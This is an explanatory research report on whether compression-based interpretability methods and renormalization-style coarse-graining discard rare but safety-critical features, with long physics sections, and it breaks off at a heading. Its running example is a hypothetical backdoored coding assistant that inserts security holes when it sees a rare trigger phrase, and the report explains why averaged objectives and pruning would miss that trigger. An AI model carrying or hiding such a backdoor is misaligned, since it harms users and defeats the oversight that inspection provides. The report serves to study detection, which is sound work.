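# Does compression-based interpretability discard rare but safety-critical features?

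## What is compression-based interpretability, and what is a rare, safety-critical feature?

Interpretability research explains what a neural network does by examining its internal state. A language model computes thousands of numbers at every layer for each word of its input, too many for anyone to examine one by one. Compression-based interpretability covers any method that instead explains the network with a shorter description, such as a list of active components or a diagram of a dozen parts. The description is chosen to preserve some quantity, such as reconstruction accuracy (how closely it rebuilds the original numbers) or the network's loss (how far off its predictions are).

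Compression removes whatever contributes little to the quantity being preserved. This is intended and usually harmless. But some part of a network might do almost nothing on ordinary inputs and still produce a dangerous action on an unusual one, and compression could remove that part too.

As a running example, suppose a coding assistant writes sound code unless a request contains a certain odd phrase, in which case it inserts a security hole. The phrase is so rare that the network detects it on one token in a million (a token is a word or piece of a word). If the network has an internal signal for the phrase, we will call that signal the trigger feature.

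### Activations, features and superposition

A neuron is a single unit of a network, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. A list of *d* activations is a point in a *d*-dimensional activation space. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, *d* is 768.

Single neurons can be hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and many of them now study features instead. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require a feature's activation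 both to predict the concept and to have a causal bearing on it.

On this picture an activation vector **x** is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **b** is a constant vector, **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is that feature's strength on this input, which is zero for most features.

Under the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than its activation space has dimensions. Only *d* directions can be exactly perpendicular in *d* dimensions, but many more can be nearly perpendicular, and features that share the space this way interfere only a little as long as few are active together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this case as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Superposition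 works well for features that are sparse in the training data, so a network can store many rare ones.

Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, not an established fact, and researchers challenged it directly in late 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that it was the wrong explanation for the best-known mixed neurons in an early image model. He also estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) in one language model have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. If these findings hold up, researchers may be able to interpret neurons directly, but they would still have to choose which neurons to leave out of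 an explanation.

### Principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the older of the two standard ways to shorten an activation vector. The analyst collects activations over a dataset, subtracts their mean, and finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. Keeping the top *k* directions gives the smallest average squared error that any *k*-dimensional linear summary can achieve, and that error equals the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. PCA discards the lowest-variance directions first, which are those along which activations differ least across the dataset.

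An autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild its own input. With a narrow middle layer it does a similar job to PCA, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out in their primer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a middle layer that can be wider than its input, and saves space by using only a few units at a time. Each unit is a latent, meant to stand for one feature (many papers call the latents themselves features), and the number of latents is the dictionary size. The encoder computes each latent's strength *f*ᵢ as a weighted sum of the activations, with negative results set to zero. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions in proportion to those strengths, which gives the reconstruction **x̂**. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs to minimise

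$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\|\mathbf{x}_n-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_n\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}_n)\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\Big)$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the training corpus, **x**ₙ is the activation vector on token *n*, and double bars denote vector length. The left-hand term in the brackets is the squared reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty. λ sets the tradeoff between reconstruction error and feature activity. The penalty includes the length of **d**ᵢ because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every *f*ᵢ and lengthening the directions to compensate.

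Templeton and colleagues applied this to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The team called its set of features incomplete.

The loss is an average over a corpus, so the effect of omitting the trigger feature depends on how often it is active. Suppose the feature adds a vector of length *a* on a share *p* of tokens, in a direction that no other latent covers. Omitting it then adds *pa*² to the average error. If it is active on one token in a million, this is a millionth of the total squared length, even if the feature makes up the whole of a typical-sized activation vector whenever it is active. Omitting the feature also reduces the penalty in proportion to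 *p*, so in this simple model rarity counts against a feature only when latents or training data are limited, as they are in practice.

### What the compressing methods have in common

Another kind of short description is a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that is enough to produce some behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero, and wrote 20 simple tasks for them. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that still reached a target loss when every other node was frozen at its average activation over the pretraining data. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 edges.

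Other work on circuits uses similar standards. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures faithfulness as the average divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's over a test set. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) accepts a circuit if task accuracy falls by no more than a small tolerance.

A related procedure in physics, the renormalization group (RG), repeatedly replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables (coarse-graining) and then rescales it. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to use RG in interpretability. They observe that existing tools already coarse-grain, each with its own cutoff and its own notion of what is relevant.

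| Method | Description budget | Quantity to preserve | Average taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Directions kept | Variance of the activations | A dataset of activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | Dictionary size and latents active per token | Squared reconstruction error | Tokens in a corpus |
| Pruned circuit | Nodes and edges kept | Loss or accuracy on a task | Prompts for that task |
| RG-style coarse-graining | A cutoff scale | Chosen observables (measurable quantities) | The distribution of the system's states |

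The right-hand column shows where the trigger feature can be lost. Suppose an analyst prunes the sabotaging model using ordinary coding requests. The trigger feature's average activation is close to zero, so freezing it at that average changes nothing on those requests. The resulting circuit writes sound code and matches the full model on every test prompt, but it no longer contains the sabotage.

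### Interpretability as minimum description length

Some researchers define a good explanation by how well it compresses the data. The minimum description length (MDL) principle holds that the best explanation of some data is the shortest one that still accounts for them. Bricken and colleagues tried an information measure of this kind on their SAEs in 2023 but dropped it because it did not generally track how interpretable the latents looked. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) developed the idea in full.

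They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend, who needs the latents' strengths for each token and, once only, the decoder. With a lot of data the one-off cost becomes negligible. If *L*₀ latents out of *D* are active on a token and each strength takes *B* bits, the message per token needs at most about

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, where log₂ *D* is the cost of saying which latent is meant. For a public GPT-2 SAE with 65 active latents out of 25,000, at 7 bits each, that makes 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could hold one latent for every possible 128-token text. The paper prints 13,993 bits for that case, apparently by multiplying where its formula adds. The formula itself gives about 2,006, still longer than the ordinary SAE's message.

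In a test on images of handwritten digits, the SAE that gave the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. The latents of sparser SAEs looked like whole digits from the dataset, and those of denser SAEs looked like small fragments.

The comparison is a little unfair, as Ayonrinde and colleagues say, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance and the other two codes lose nothing. Their formal definition allows some loss, since it takes the minimum description length to be the shortest one whose loss stays below a tolerance ε. The effect on rare features depends on whether ε applies to each activation or to an average. If every activation had to meet it, omitting a strong trigger feature would exceed the tolerance on the first token where the phrase occurred. In the digit experiment, however, they matched SAEs on mean squared error, which can stay low despite large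 errors on very few inputs.

An SAE can describe "A and B together" as the sum of two latents, or give the combination its own latent. When A and B are only weakly correlated, the two separate latents take fewer bits. The combination gets its own latent when it occurs often enough to save more bits than the extra latent adds. A rare trigger, such as a secret phrase made of ordinary words, would not occur that often.

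Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, applied the principle to a network's weights instead of its activations. They look for components that are individually simple, with as few as possible needed for any one input. The components must add up to the original weights, so in theory nothing is lost. But they test how few components suffice over the training distribution, so the objective is again an average.

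### Four meanings of "small"

A feature can be small in at least four ways, and arguments about what compression discards often slide between them.

In this report, a rare feature is one that is seldom active. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens of the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Their SAE still found a latent for it, and deleting that latent damaged the model's predictions of Arabic text. They called the feature "effectively invisible" when viewed through individual neurons. The trigger feature is over a thousand times rarer than Arabic script. Barez and colleagues mention 0.01% as a possible activation rate below which to count a latent as dead, meaning wasted capacity. A latent that tracked the trigger phrase perfectly would be active a hundred times less often than that.

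Low variance is not the same as rarity. A feature that takes the value *a* on a share *p* of tokens, and zero elsewhere, has variance *p*(1 − *p*)*a*². In an all-English dataset, a feature for "this is English" would be active all the time at about the same strength, so its variance would be close to zero, yet deleting it might disrupt every prediction. Conversely, a feature active on one token in a million with a strength of 1,000 has more variance than one active half the time with a strength of 1.

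Deleting a rare feature may barely change average loss. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, deleted the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised sub-networks of a Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. The result may not carry over to every model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that those in the Gemma 3 family had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons on each token. Even a serious failure on rare text could fall well within that limit. If deleting the trigger feature made the loss ten times worse on one typical token in a million, average loss would rise by about 0.0009%. However, this method ranks activations by strength on each token separately, so a neuron that is silent on ordinary text but responds strongly to the trigger phrase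 would be kept on the tokens where it responds. A method can therefore discard most of a network's activity and still keep a rare feature.

Finally, a feature may have little effect on a named behaviour. Whatever a model uses to recognise Arabic doesn't matter when it closes a Python string, so an analyst explaining how the model closes strings can safely drop it. A safety-critical feature is one whose presence or absence changes whether the model does something dangerous, so by definition it has a large effect on that behaviour, even if it is small by the other measures. The trigger feature is rare, has low variance unless it is very strong, and barely changes the average loss, but it determines whether the code contains a vulnerability. However, an analyst can measure that effect directly only if someone has named the behaviour and has inputs that produce it.

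A feature connected with danger doesn't have to be rare. Templeton and colleagues found features for security vulnerabilities and backdoors in code, but warned against reading too much into them, since a model may have features for lying without telling any lies. In the running example, the model might regularly use its features for insecure code when reviewing other people's programs, and only the link from the phrase to the sabotage would have to be rare.

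### Features the tool misses and features the model lacks

An explanation can lack a trigger feature for two reasons. The network may represent the trigger phrase while the tool has no latent, direction or node for it, or the network may never have learned the phrase, in which case the omission is correct.

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two cutoffs. A network's implicit cutoff is the finest structure it managed to learn from its data with finite resources. An analysis tool adds an explicit cutoff, set by choices such as dictionary size or the share of variance to keep. Greenspan and colleagues argue that a good explicit cutoff should match the implicit one. They also read low-variance directions as one sign that a network treats many directions as irrelevant to a given task. That reading could be wrong for a trigger feature, whose variance may be low only because the trigger phrase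 is rare.

An analyst who has examples of the phrase can tell the two cases apart with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. If the probe detects the phrase in fresh examples and no latent does, the activations contained the information and the SAE missed it. The analyst can then test whether the model uses that information by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the sabotage stops. A failed probe is less conclusive, since the network might represent the phrase nonlinearly or at another layer. The network might also have no separate feature for the phrase, only features for its ordinary words and later weights that respond to the combination. An SAE could then reconstruct every activation perfectly and still have no latent that marks the trigger.

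## How does renormalization decide what to discard?

Physicists use the renormalization group (RG) to find out which microscopic details of a system affect its behaviour at large scales. Each atom in a piece of iron is a tiny magnet, but physicists can predict how the iron's overall magnetism fades near a certain temperature without knowing most details of how the atoms interact. RG explains why those details aren't needed.

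In their primer, Greenspan and colleagues describe an RG step in two parts. The physicist first coarse-grains the system, eliminating the variables that describe its finest detail by summing over all the values they could take. The physicist then rescales, measuring lengths in larger units so that the coarser system has the same form as the original and the step can be repeated. The eliminated variables still have an effect, because removing them changes the couplings, the parameters that set how strongly the remaining variables interact. Repeating the step gives a sequence of couplings called the flow.

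### A worked example: the Ising chain

The Ising model is the standard simple model of a magnet. Each site *i* has a spin *s*ᵢ, which is either +1 or −1. In the one-dimensional version the spins sit in a line, each interacting with its two neighbours, and the probability of any arrangement is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(K\sum_i s_i s_{i+1}\Big)$$

The coupling *K* is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature. When *K* is large, the chain is cold and neighbouring spins nearly always match. When *K* is zero, the spins are independent.

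To coarse-grain the chain, eliminate every second spin. Take three neighbours *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, and sum over the two values of the middle one:

$$\sum_{s_2=\pm1} e^{K s_2(s_1+s_3)} = 2\cosh\big[K(s_1+s_3)\big]$$

This equals 2 cosh 2*K* if *s*₁ and *s*₃ agree, and 2 if they disagree. A direct coupling *K*′ between *s*₁ and *s*₃ would make agreement more likely than disagreement by a factor of *e*^(2*K*′). The two descriptions therefore match if *e*^(2*K*′) = cosh 2*K*, which rearranges to

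$$\tanh K' = (\tanh K)^2$$

The coarser chain is another Ising chain with a weaker coupling. Starting from *K* = 1, successive steps give 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11.

Three steps eliminate seven of every eight spins, so neighbours in the coarse chain were originally eight sites apart. In an Ising chain, the average product of two spins *n* sites apart is (tanh *K*)ⁿ. This is 0.11 both for spins eight sites apart in the original chain and for neighbours in the coarse chain. The procedure preserves the correlations between surviving spins exactly, although the coarse chain no longer contains the values of the eliminated spins.

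A fixed point is a set of couplings that an RG step leaves unchanged. The Ising chain has one at *K* = 0, where the spins are independent, and one at infinite *K*, where the temperature is zero and all the spins agree. At any temperature above zero, the chain flows towards *K* = 0, so it looks random over long enough distances.

### Relevance is growth, not frequency

Near a fixed point, the effect of an RG step on a small parameter *g* is usually simple. If each step makes the spacing between variables *b* times larger, then

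$$g' = b^{\,y} g$$

The parameter is relevant if the exponent *y* is positive, so that *g* grows under coarse-graining, and irrelevant if *y* is negative, so that *g* shrinks. If *y* is zero, the parameter is marginal, and we need a more careful calculation to tell whether it slowly grows or shrinks.

How rare a feature is does not determine whether RG discards it, as a very cold Ising chain shows. The probability that two neighbours disagree is 1/(1 + *e*^(2*K*)), so at *K* = 5 only about one link in 22,000 joins spins that disagree. While *K* is large, the recursion above gives *e*^(−2*K*′) ≈ 2*e*^(−2*K*), so the share of disagreeing neighbours roughly doubles at each step. After 14 steps they make up about 39% of all neighbouring pairs. Anyone who ignored the disagreements because they were rare would wrongly conclude that the whole chain was magnetized, when it actually breaks up into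 aligned stretches. *Strong disorder RG approach of random systems* gives the typical length of these stretches as about *e*^(2*J*/*T*), where *J* is the interaction energy and *T* the temperature. This is long in a cold chain but always finite.

A parameter can also be weak and still be relevant. In a two-dimensional Ising magnet at its critical temperature (the temperature at which magnetism disappears), a uniform magnetic field grows by a factor of about 3.7 each time the length scale doubles. So a field that is a million times too weak to matter at the scale of single spins becomes important after about eleven doublings.

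Relevance also depends on the scale at which someone measures an observable, so Greenspan and colleagues call it "not an absolute notion". The physicist has to specify which large-scale behaviour the coarse description should preserve before asking which parameters affect it.

### Why different materials behave alike

In two or more dimensions, the Ising model has another fixed point at its critical temperature. The only relevant parameters there are the distance from the critical temperature and the external magnetic field. The effects of other details, such as the shape of the lattice or a weak interaction between more distant spins, shrink with each step. Systems that differ only in these details flow to the same fixed point and have the same large-scale behaviour, a phenomenon physicists call universality.

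The evidence for universality comes from critical exponents, which describe how quantities change close to the critical temperature *T*_c. Just below it, the magnetization *m* (the average spin) follows

$$m \propto (T_c - T)^{\beta}$$

Vojta reports in *Rare region effects at classical, quantum, and nonequilibrium phase transitions* that the critical exponent β is about 0.32 for all three-dimensional Ising magnets and 1/8 for all two-dimensional ones. Vojta (2013) explains in *Phases and phase transitions in disordered quantum systems* that liquids approaching the point where they become indistinguishable from their vapour also share one set of exponents, whatever they are made of. Near a critical point, the correlation length (the distance over which fluctuations are linked) becomes very large, so the system in effect averages over huge numbers of atoms.

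Universality covers only what the systems share at large scales. Two magnets with the same β can have quite different critical temperatures.

Coarse-graining is also rarely as clean as it is in the chain. Eliminating spins from a two-dimensional Ising model in the same way gives an exact result with couplings between distant spins that the original model lacked. Greenspan and colleagues point out that dropping these couplings by hand makes the model manageable again, but the coarse description no longer preserves the observables exactly. Dropping them is a separate approximation that needs its own justification.

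### Parameters that shrink but cannot be dropped

An irrelevant parameter shrinks towards zero under coarse-graining, so setting it to zero is usually safe. But some irrelevant parameters are called dangerously irrelevant, because setting them to zero changes the large-scale behaviour.

The standard example comes from Landau theory, an approximate theory of magnets that treats the magnetization *m* as a single number. At equilibrium, *m* takes the value that minimises the free energy

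$$F = r m^2 + u m^4$$

Here *r* measures the distance from the critical temperature and is negative below it, and *u* is positive. Setting the slope of *F* to zero gives *m* = 0, or

$$m^2 = -\frac{r}{2u}$$

When *r* is negative, the nonzero solutions have the lowest free energy, so the material is magnetized.

Landau theory ignores fluctuations from place to place. For Ising magnets, it gives the wrong critical exponents in two and three dimensions but the right ones in more than four, where fluctuations matter less. Nobody can build a five-dimensional magnet, but Kenna and Berche (2024) note in *Scaling and Finite-Size Scaling above the Upper Critical Dimension* that longer-range interactions lower the threshold dimension, which brings the same physics within reach of experiments.

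When lengths grow by a factor *b* in *d* dimensions, *u* changes by a factor of *b*^(4−*d*). It is marginal in four dimensions and irrelevant in five, where it halves each time lengths double. After ten doublings it is less than a thousandth its original size. But however small *u* becomes, it is the only thing in the formula that keeps the magnetization finite when *r* is negative. If *u* were exactly zero, *F* = *rm*² would fall without limit as *m* increases, and the predicted magnetization would be infinite.

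The same mistake can produce a plausible wrong answer instead of an obviously absurd one. In five dimensions, RG relates the magnetization at one scale to the magnetization at another:

$$m(r,u) = b^{-3/2}\, m(b^2 r,\; u/b)$$

Below the critical temperature, choosing *b* = |*r*|^(−1/2) turns this into

$$m(r,u) = |r|^{3/4}\, m\big(-1,\; u|r|^{1/2}\big)$$

As the temperature approaches its critical value, *r* goes to zero and so does the second argument on the right. Landau's formula gives *m*(−1, *u*) = (2*u*)^(−1/2), which grows without limit as *u* goes to zero. This contributes another factor of |*r*|^(−1/4), so β is 1/2. Assuming that the function approaches a constant would give the incorrect value of 3/4.

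Michael Fisher worked out this explanation, which *Phase transitions above the upper critical dimension* (Berche, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) traces to an appendix of a course he taught in 1982. Fisher thought that RG itself was sound and that the error lay in an unstated assumption about how the function behaved. He considered such cases "although not common", "not truly exceptional".

Whether *u* is dangerous depends on the observable. Substituting the equilibrium value of *m* into the free energy gives *F* = −*r*²/(4*u*) below the critical temperature. The specific heat (the heat needed to warm the material by one degree) depends on the second derivative of *F* with respect to *r*, whose size is 1/(2*u*), so setting *u* to zero makes the specific heat infinite as well. The susceptibility (how strongly the magnetization responds to a small field) is 1/(2*r*) above the critical temperature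 and 1/(4|*r*|) below it. Neither expression contains *u*, so a physicist interested only in the susceptibility could have concluded that *u* was harmless.

*Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* formally defines a dangerous irrelevant variable as one that is irrelevant in the RG sense but makes the free energy density, or one of its low-order derivatives, diverge. The consequences can be hard to trace, and physicists have spent decades working out those of one such variable, *u*, in one of their simplest models. Hyperscaling is the relation *d*ν = 2 − α, where *d* is the number of dimensions, ν describes how the correlation length diverges and α how the specific heat does. It fails in five dimensions, where ν is 1/2 and α is 0, so the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 2. Fisher's explanation accounted for the thermodynamic exponents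 but not for this failure. Berche and colleagues argue that *u* is dangerous for the correlation length too, and that accounting for this restores hyperscaling in a modified form, with *d*ν divided by a new exponent that equals 5/4 in five dimensions. They regard the case of magnets with free edges as still incomplete.

### When rare regions dominate

The parameter *u* is small but not rare, because it is present everywhere in the magnet. The behaviour of some materials, however, depends on structures that hardly ever occur.

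Real crystals contain impurities and missing atoms, which physicists call disorder. Physicists usually judge whether disorder matters by how its average strength changes under coarse-graining. If a magnet is divided into blocks about as wide as the correlation length, each block has its own local critical temperature. This temperature varies less from block to block as the blocks get larger, because each average includes more atoms. The disorder is irrelevant if these variations shrink faster than the distance to the critical temperature. This condition, *d*ν > 2, is called the Harris criterion.

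The three-dimensional Heisenberg magnet, whose spins can point in any direction, has a ν of about 0.70, so it meets the criterion. The three-dimensional Ising magnet, with a ν of about 0.63, does not, and disorder changes its ν to about 0.68. The two-dimensional Ising magnet is exactly at the boundary, with *d*ν = 2. This case was long controversial, but Vojta (2018), in *Disorder in quantum many-body systems*, reports strong evidence from simulations that the disorder shrinks very slowly.

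This criterion concerns only the average behaviour of the disorder. Suppose 20% of the atoms in a magnet are missing at random. The gaps weaken the magnet and lower its critical temperature. Any given block of 100 sites has only about one chance in five billion of having no gaps, but a large enough sample will contain such blocks, which are called rare regions. Between the critical temperature of the damaged magnet and that of a perfect one, the spins in a rare region line up and behave like one large spin, while the surrounding material remains unmagnetized. Robert Griffiths proved in 1969 that rare regions make the free energy singular (not a smooth function) throughout this temperature range.

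The probability of a rare region of volume *V* falls off as *e*^(−*cV*), where *c* depends on how many atoms are missing. Vojta observes that standard approaches based on perturbation theory, including perturbative RG, therefore miss rare regions. *Quantum phase transitions in electronic systems* reports that when researchers approximately included rare regions in the theory of magnetic transitions in metals, they found a new term that the conventional theory lacked.

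Whether the omission matters depends on how quickly a region's contribution grows with its size. In an ordinary magnet, a region's contribution to the susceptibility grows as *V*², so a complete block of 100 sites contributes 10,000 times as much as a single spin. That is far too little to offset odds of one in five billion. Vojta concludes that the resulting effects on equilibrium properties are probably too weak to observe.

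Quantum magnets near absolute zero are different. There, a rare region's contribution to the susceptibility grows exponentially, as *e*^(*aV*), where *a* depends on the strength of the interactions. Multiplying by the probability gives *e*^((*a*−*c*)*V*), so if *a* is larger than *c*, the larger and rarer regions contribute more in total than the smaller ones. As the temperature approaches zero, the susceptibility of the whole material then grows without limit, even though most of it is not magnetized. Vojta sorts the possibilities into three classes:

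| Behaviour of a single rare region | Effect on the whole material | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution grows as a power of its volume | Negligible for equilibrium properties | Ordinary magnet with atoms missing at random |
| Contribution grows exponentially with its volume | Strong, and can make the susceptibility infinite before the material as a whole is magnetized | Quantum Ising magnet at zero temperature |
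| Region becomes magnetized independently | No sharp transition, because different parts change at different points | Ordinary Ising magnet with randomly varying layers |

Some systems in the middle row also satisfy the Harris criterion. Their average disorder shrinks to zero under coarse-graining and their critical exponents match those of a material without disorder, but rare regions still have strong effects near the transition. Researchers have found this combination at a nonequilibrium phase transition. Checking that the average disorder is irrelevant would not have revealed the effects of the rare regions.

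Here too, whether rare regions matter depends on the observable. They barely affect the equilibrium properties of an ordinary magnet, but they control how it changes over long times. A large aligned region reverses only when a boundary between up and down spins forms and moves across it, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the boundary's area. The largest regions therefore still point in their original direction long after the rest of the material has lost any trace of its earlier state. An experimenter who can ignore these regions when measuring the susceptibility has to account for them when measuring how slowly the magnet relaxes.

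### An RG method that keeps rare regions

The usual block methods treat every part of a material the same way, for example by replacing each block of a given size with one large spin. In 1979 Ma, Dasgupta and Hu introduced an alternative, now called strong-disorder RG, which removes variables in order of energy. Daniel Fisher developed it further in the 1990s. Vojta demonstrates it on a chain of quantum spins in which neighbours *i* and *i* + 1 have a random coupling *J*ᵢ, and each spin has a random transverse field *B*ᵢ that tends to flip it. At each step the physicist finds the largest coupling or field in the chain.

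If the largest is a field, say *B*₃, that spin flips too readily to contribute to the magnetization. The physicist removes it and joins its neighbours with a new coupling

$$\tilde J = \frac{J_2 J_3}{B_3}$$

If the largest is a coupling, say *J*₂, the two spins it connects are locked together. The physicist replaces them with a single spin whose magnetic moment is the sum of theirs and whose field is

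$$\tilde B = \frac{B_2 B_3}{J_2}$$

Both formulas come from treating the neighbouring terms as small corrections, so they are accurate when the largest term is much larger than its neighbours.

Suppose every field is 1 and most couplings are 0.1, but one rare stretch of six spins has couplings of 10. Renormalization removes the strong couplings first, by merging the spins they connect. Each merger divides the field by ten, so five mergers turn the stretch into one spin with six times the usual moment and a field of 0.00001. Renormalization then removes the ordinary spins around it, because their fields are still 1, and the merged spin remains.

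The method keeps the stretch because its low energy makes it important to the material's behaviour at low temperatures, not because it is rare. A single spin with an unusually strong field would be just as rare, but it would be among the first things the method discards.

Strong-disorder RG also differs in tracking the whole probability distribution of couplings and fields as the steps proceed, whereas a perfect crystal can often be described by a few couplings. At the critical point of this chain, the distributions broaden without limit, so the largest term stands out more and more from its neighbours and the approximation keeps improving. Iglói and Monthus note that this broadening can be used to check the method's validity, because the results become exact at large scales if it continues indefinitely but remain approximate if it stops. Some of Fisher's results also agreed with rigorous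 calculations for an equivalent model. A later review, *Strong Disorder RG approach* (Iglói and Monthus, 2018), reports numerical studies of the same kind of magnet in two, three and four dimensions, all of which found disorder growing without limit at the critical point.

### What this implies about small and rare terms

Whether a small or rare term is safe to discard depends on the observable, so physicists must choose the observable first. They can discard a term that shrinks under coarse-graining if the observable changes smoothly as the term approaches zero. In Landau theory, the susceptibility meets this condition but the magnetization does not. They can discard a rare structure if its probability multiplied by its contribution stays small, even when summed over structures of every size.

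The test for rare structures also assumes that the observable is a total or an average over the whole material, which is why rare regions need such large individual effects to matter. Safety questions are often about individual inputs instead. A single token could be enough to make the coding assistant in the running example insert a security hole. A coarse description could therefore pass the physicist's test and still leave out the trigger feature.

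## Do neural networks carry out renormalization?

A neural network turns a detailed input into more abstract descriptions, layer by layer. Since 2013, some physicists have argued that this is a form of renormalization. If they are right, a network already separates relevant features from irrelevant ones, and an analyst might be able to use that separation to decide what to leave out of an explanation.

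### Kadanoff's method and the Boltzmann machine

The best-known version of the argument is Mehta and Schwab's *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (2014), which the review *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020) calls "very influential". Mehta and Schwab connected a form of RG that Leo Kadanoff and colleagues developed in the 1970s to the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a network that learns to imitate the distribution of its training data.

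Kadanoff's method starts with a set of spins **v**, each +1 or −1, and an energy function

$$H(\mathbf{v}) = -\sum_a K_a v_a - \sum_{a,b} K_{ab} v_a v_b - \dots$$

The constants *K* are couplings, and the dots stand for terms that involve three or more spins.

The probability of an arrangement is *P*(**v**) = *e*^(−*H*(**v**))/*Z*, where *Z* is the normalizing sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The physicist then introduces a smaller set of coarse spins **h** and a coupling operator *T*(**v**, **h**), an adjustable function that describes how the coarse spins depend on the original ones. Summing over the original spins gives the energy function of the coarse system:

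$$e^{-H_{RG}(\mathbf{h})} = \sum_{\mathbf{v}} e^{T(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{h}) - H(\mathbf{v})}$$

The free energy of each system is minus the logarithm of its normalizing sum. The physicist adjusts *T* to bring the two free energies as close together as possible. The transformation is exact if

$$\sum_{\mathbf{h}} e^{T(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{h})} = 1 \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{v}$$

When this holds, *e*^*T* is the probability of the coarse spins given the original ones, and adding the coarse spins does not change the original distribution.

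An RBM also has two groups of units. The visible units **v** represent the data, the hidden units **h** are extra variables, and no two units in the same group connect directly. Its energy function is

$$E(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{v}^{\top} W\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

The matrix *W* holds the weights between visible and hidden units, and the vectors **b** and **c** set each unit's bias toward one of its two values.

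The probability of a joint state is *e*^(−*E*)/*Z*_E, where *Z*_E is the RBM's own normalizing sum. Training adjusts **b**, *W* and **c** until the RBM's distribution over the visible units, *q*(**v**), is close to the data distribution *P*(**v**).

Mehta and Schwab link the two by setting

$$T(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{h}) = -E(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{h}) + H(\mathbf{v})$$

Substituting this into Kadanoff's formula cancels *H*, so the coarse spins have exactly the distribution that the RBM gives its hidden units. The exactness condition carries over too. If τ(**v**) stands for the sum of *e*^*T* over **h**, a little algebra gives

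$$\tau(\mathbf{v}) = \frac{Z_E}{Z}\,\frac{q(\mathbf{v})}{P(\mathbf{v})}$$

The sum can equal 1 for every **v** only if the RBM reproduces the data distribution perfectly.

The algebra is correct, but the equation linking *T* to *E* is a definition, so even an RBM with random weights defines a *T*, though a very bad one. The correspondence is therefore meaningful only when the RBM matches the data well, and Mehta and Schwab note that an RBM with a limited number of hidden units cannot match an arbitrary distribution.

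### The experiment on the Ising model

For the one-dimensional Ising chain, Mehta and Schwab built a network by hand in which each layer contains every second spin of the layer below. This network reproduces the exact calculation in the previous section. They note as a shortcoming that the hidden layer contains no information about the spins it leaves out.

They then simulated the two-dimensional model on a 40 × 40 grid of spins, slightly above the critical temperature, and trained a stack of RBMs on the samples. Each RBM's hidden units served as the visible units of the next. The four layers had 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 spins. A penalty on the weights pushed most of them towards zero, so each hidden spin interacted with only a few spins in the layer below.

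After training, each hidden spin responded to a compact block of neighbouring spins. The blocks within a layer were about the same size, and they grew from layer to layer, much as they would if a physicist had repeatedly replaced small blocks with single spins. The top layer had 64 times fewer spins than the input, but its 25 spins were enough to reconstruct the large-scale pattern of individual samples, though Mehta and Schwab judged the match only qualitatively.

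The blocks are good evidence of coarse-graining, because the network's design contained no information about which spins were neighbours. They are weaker evidence of renormalization, because neighbouring spins are the most strongly correlated, so many methods that summarise spins using few connections would probably find similar blocks. The experimenters also chose to make each layer a quarter the size of the one before, which is the same reduction that 2 × 2 blocks produce. They did not report the couplings or effective temperature of the hidden layers, which would have shown whether the layers followed the flow that RG predicts.

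### Lin and Tegmark's objection

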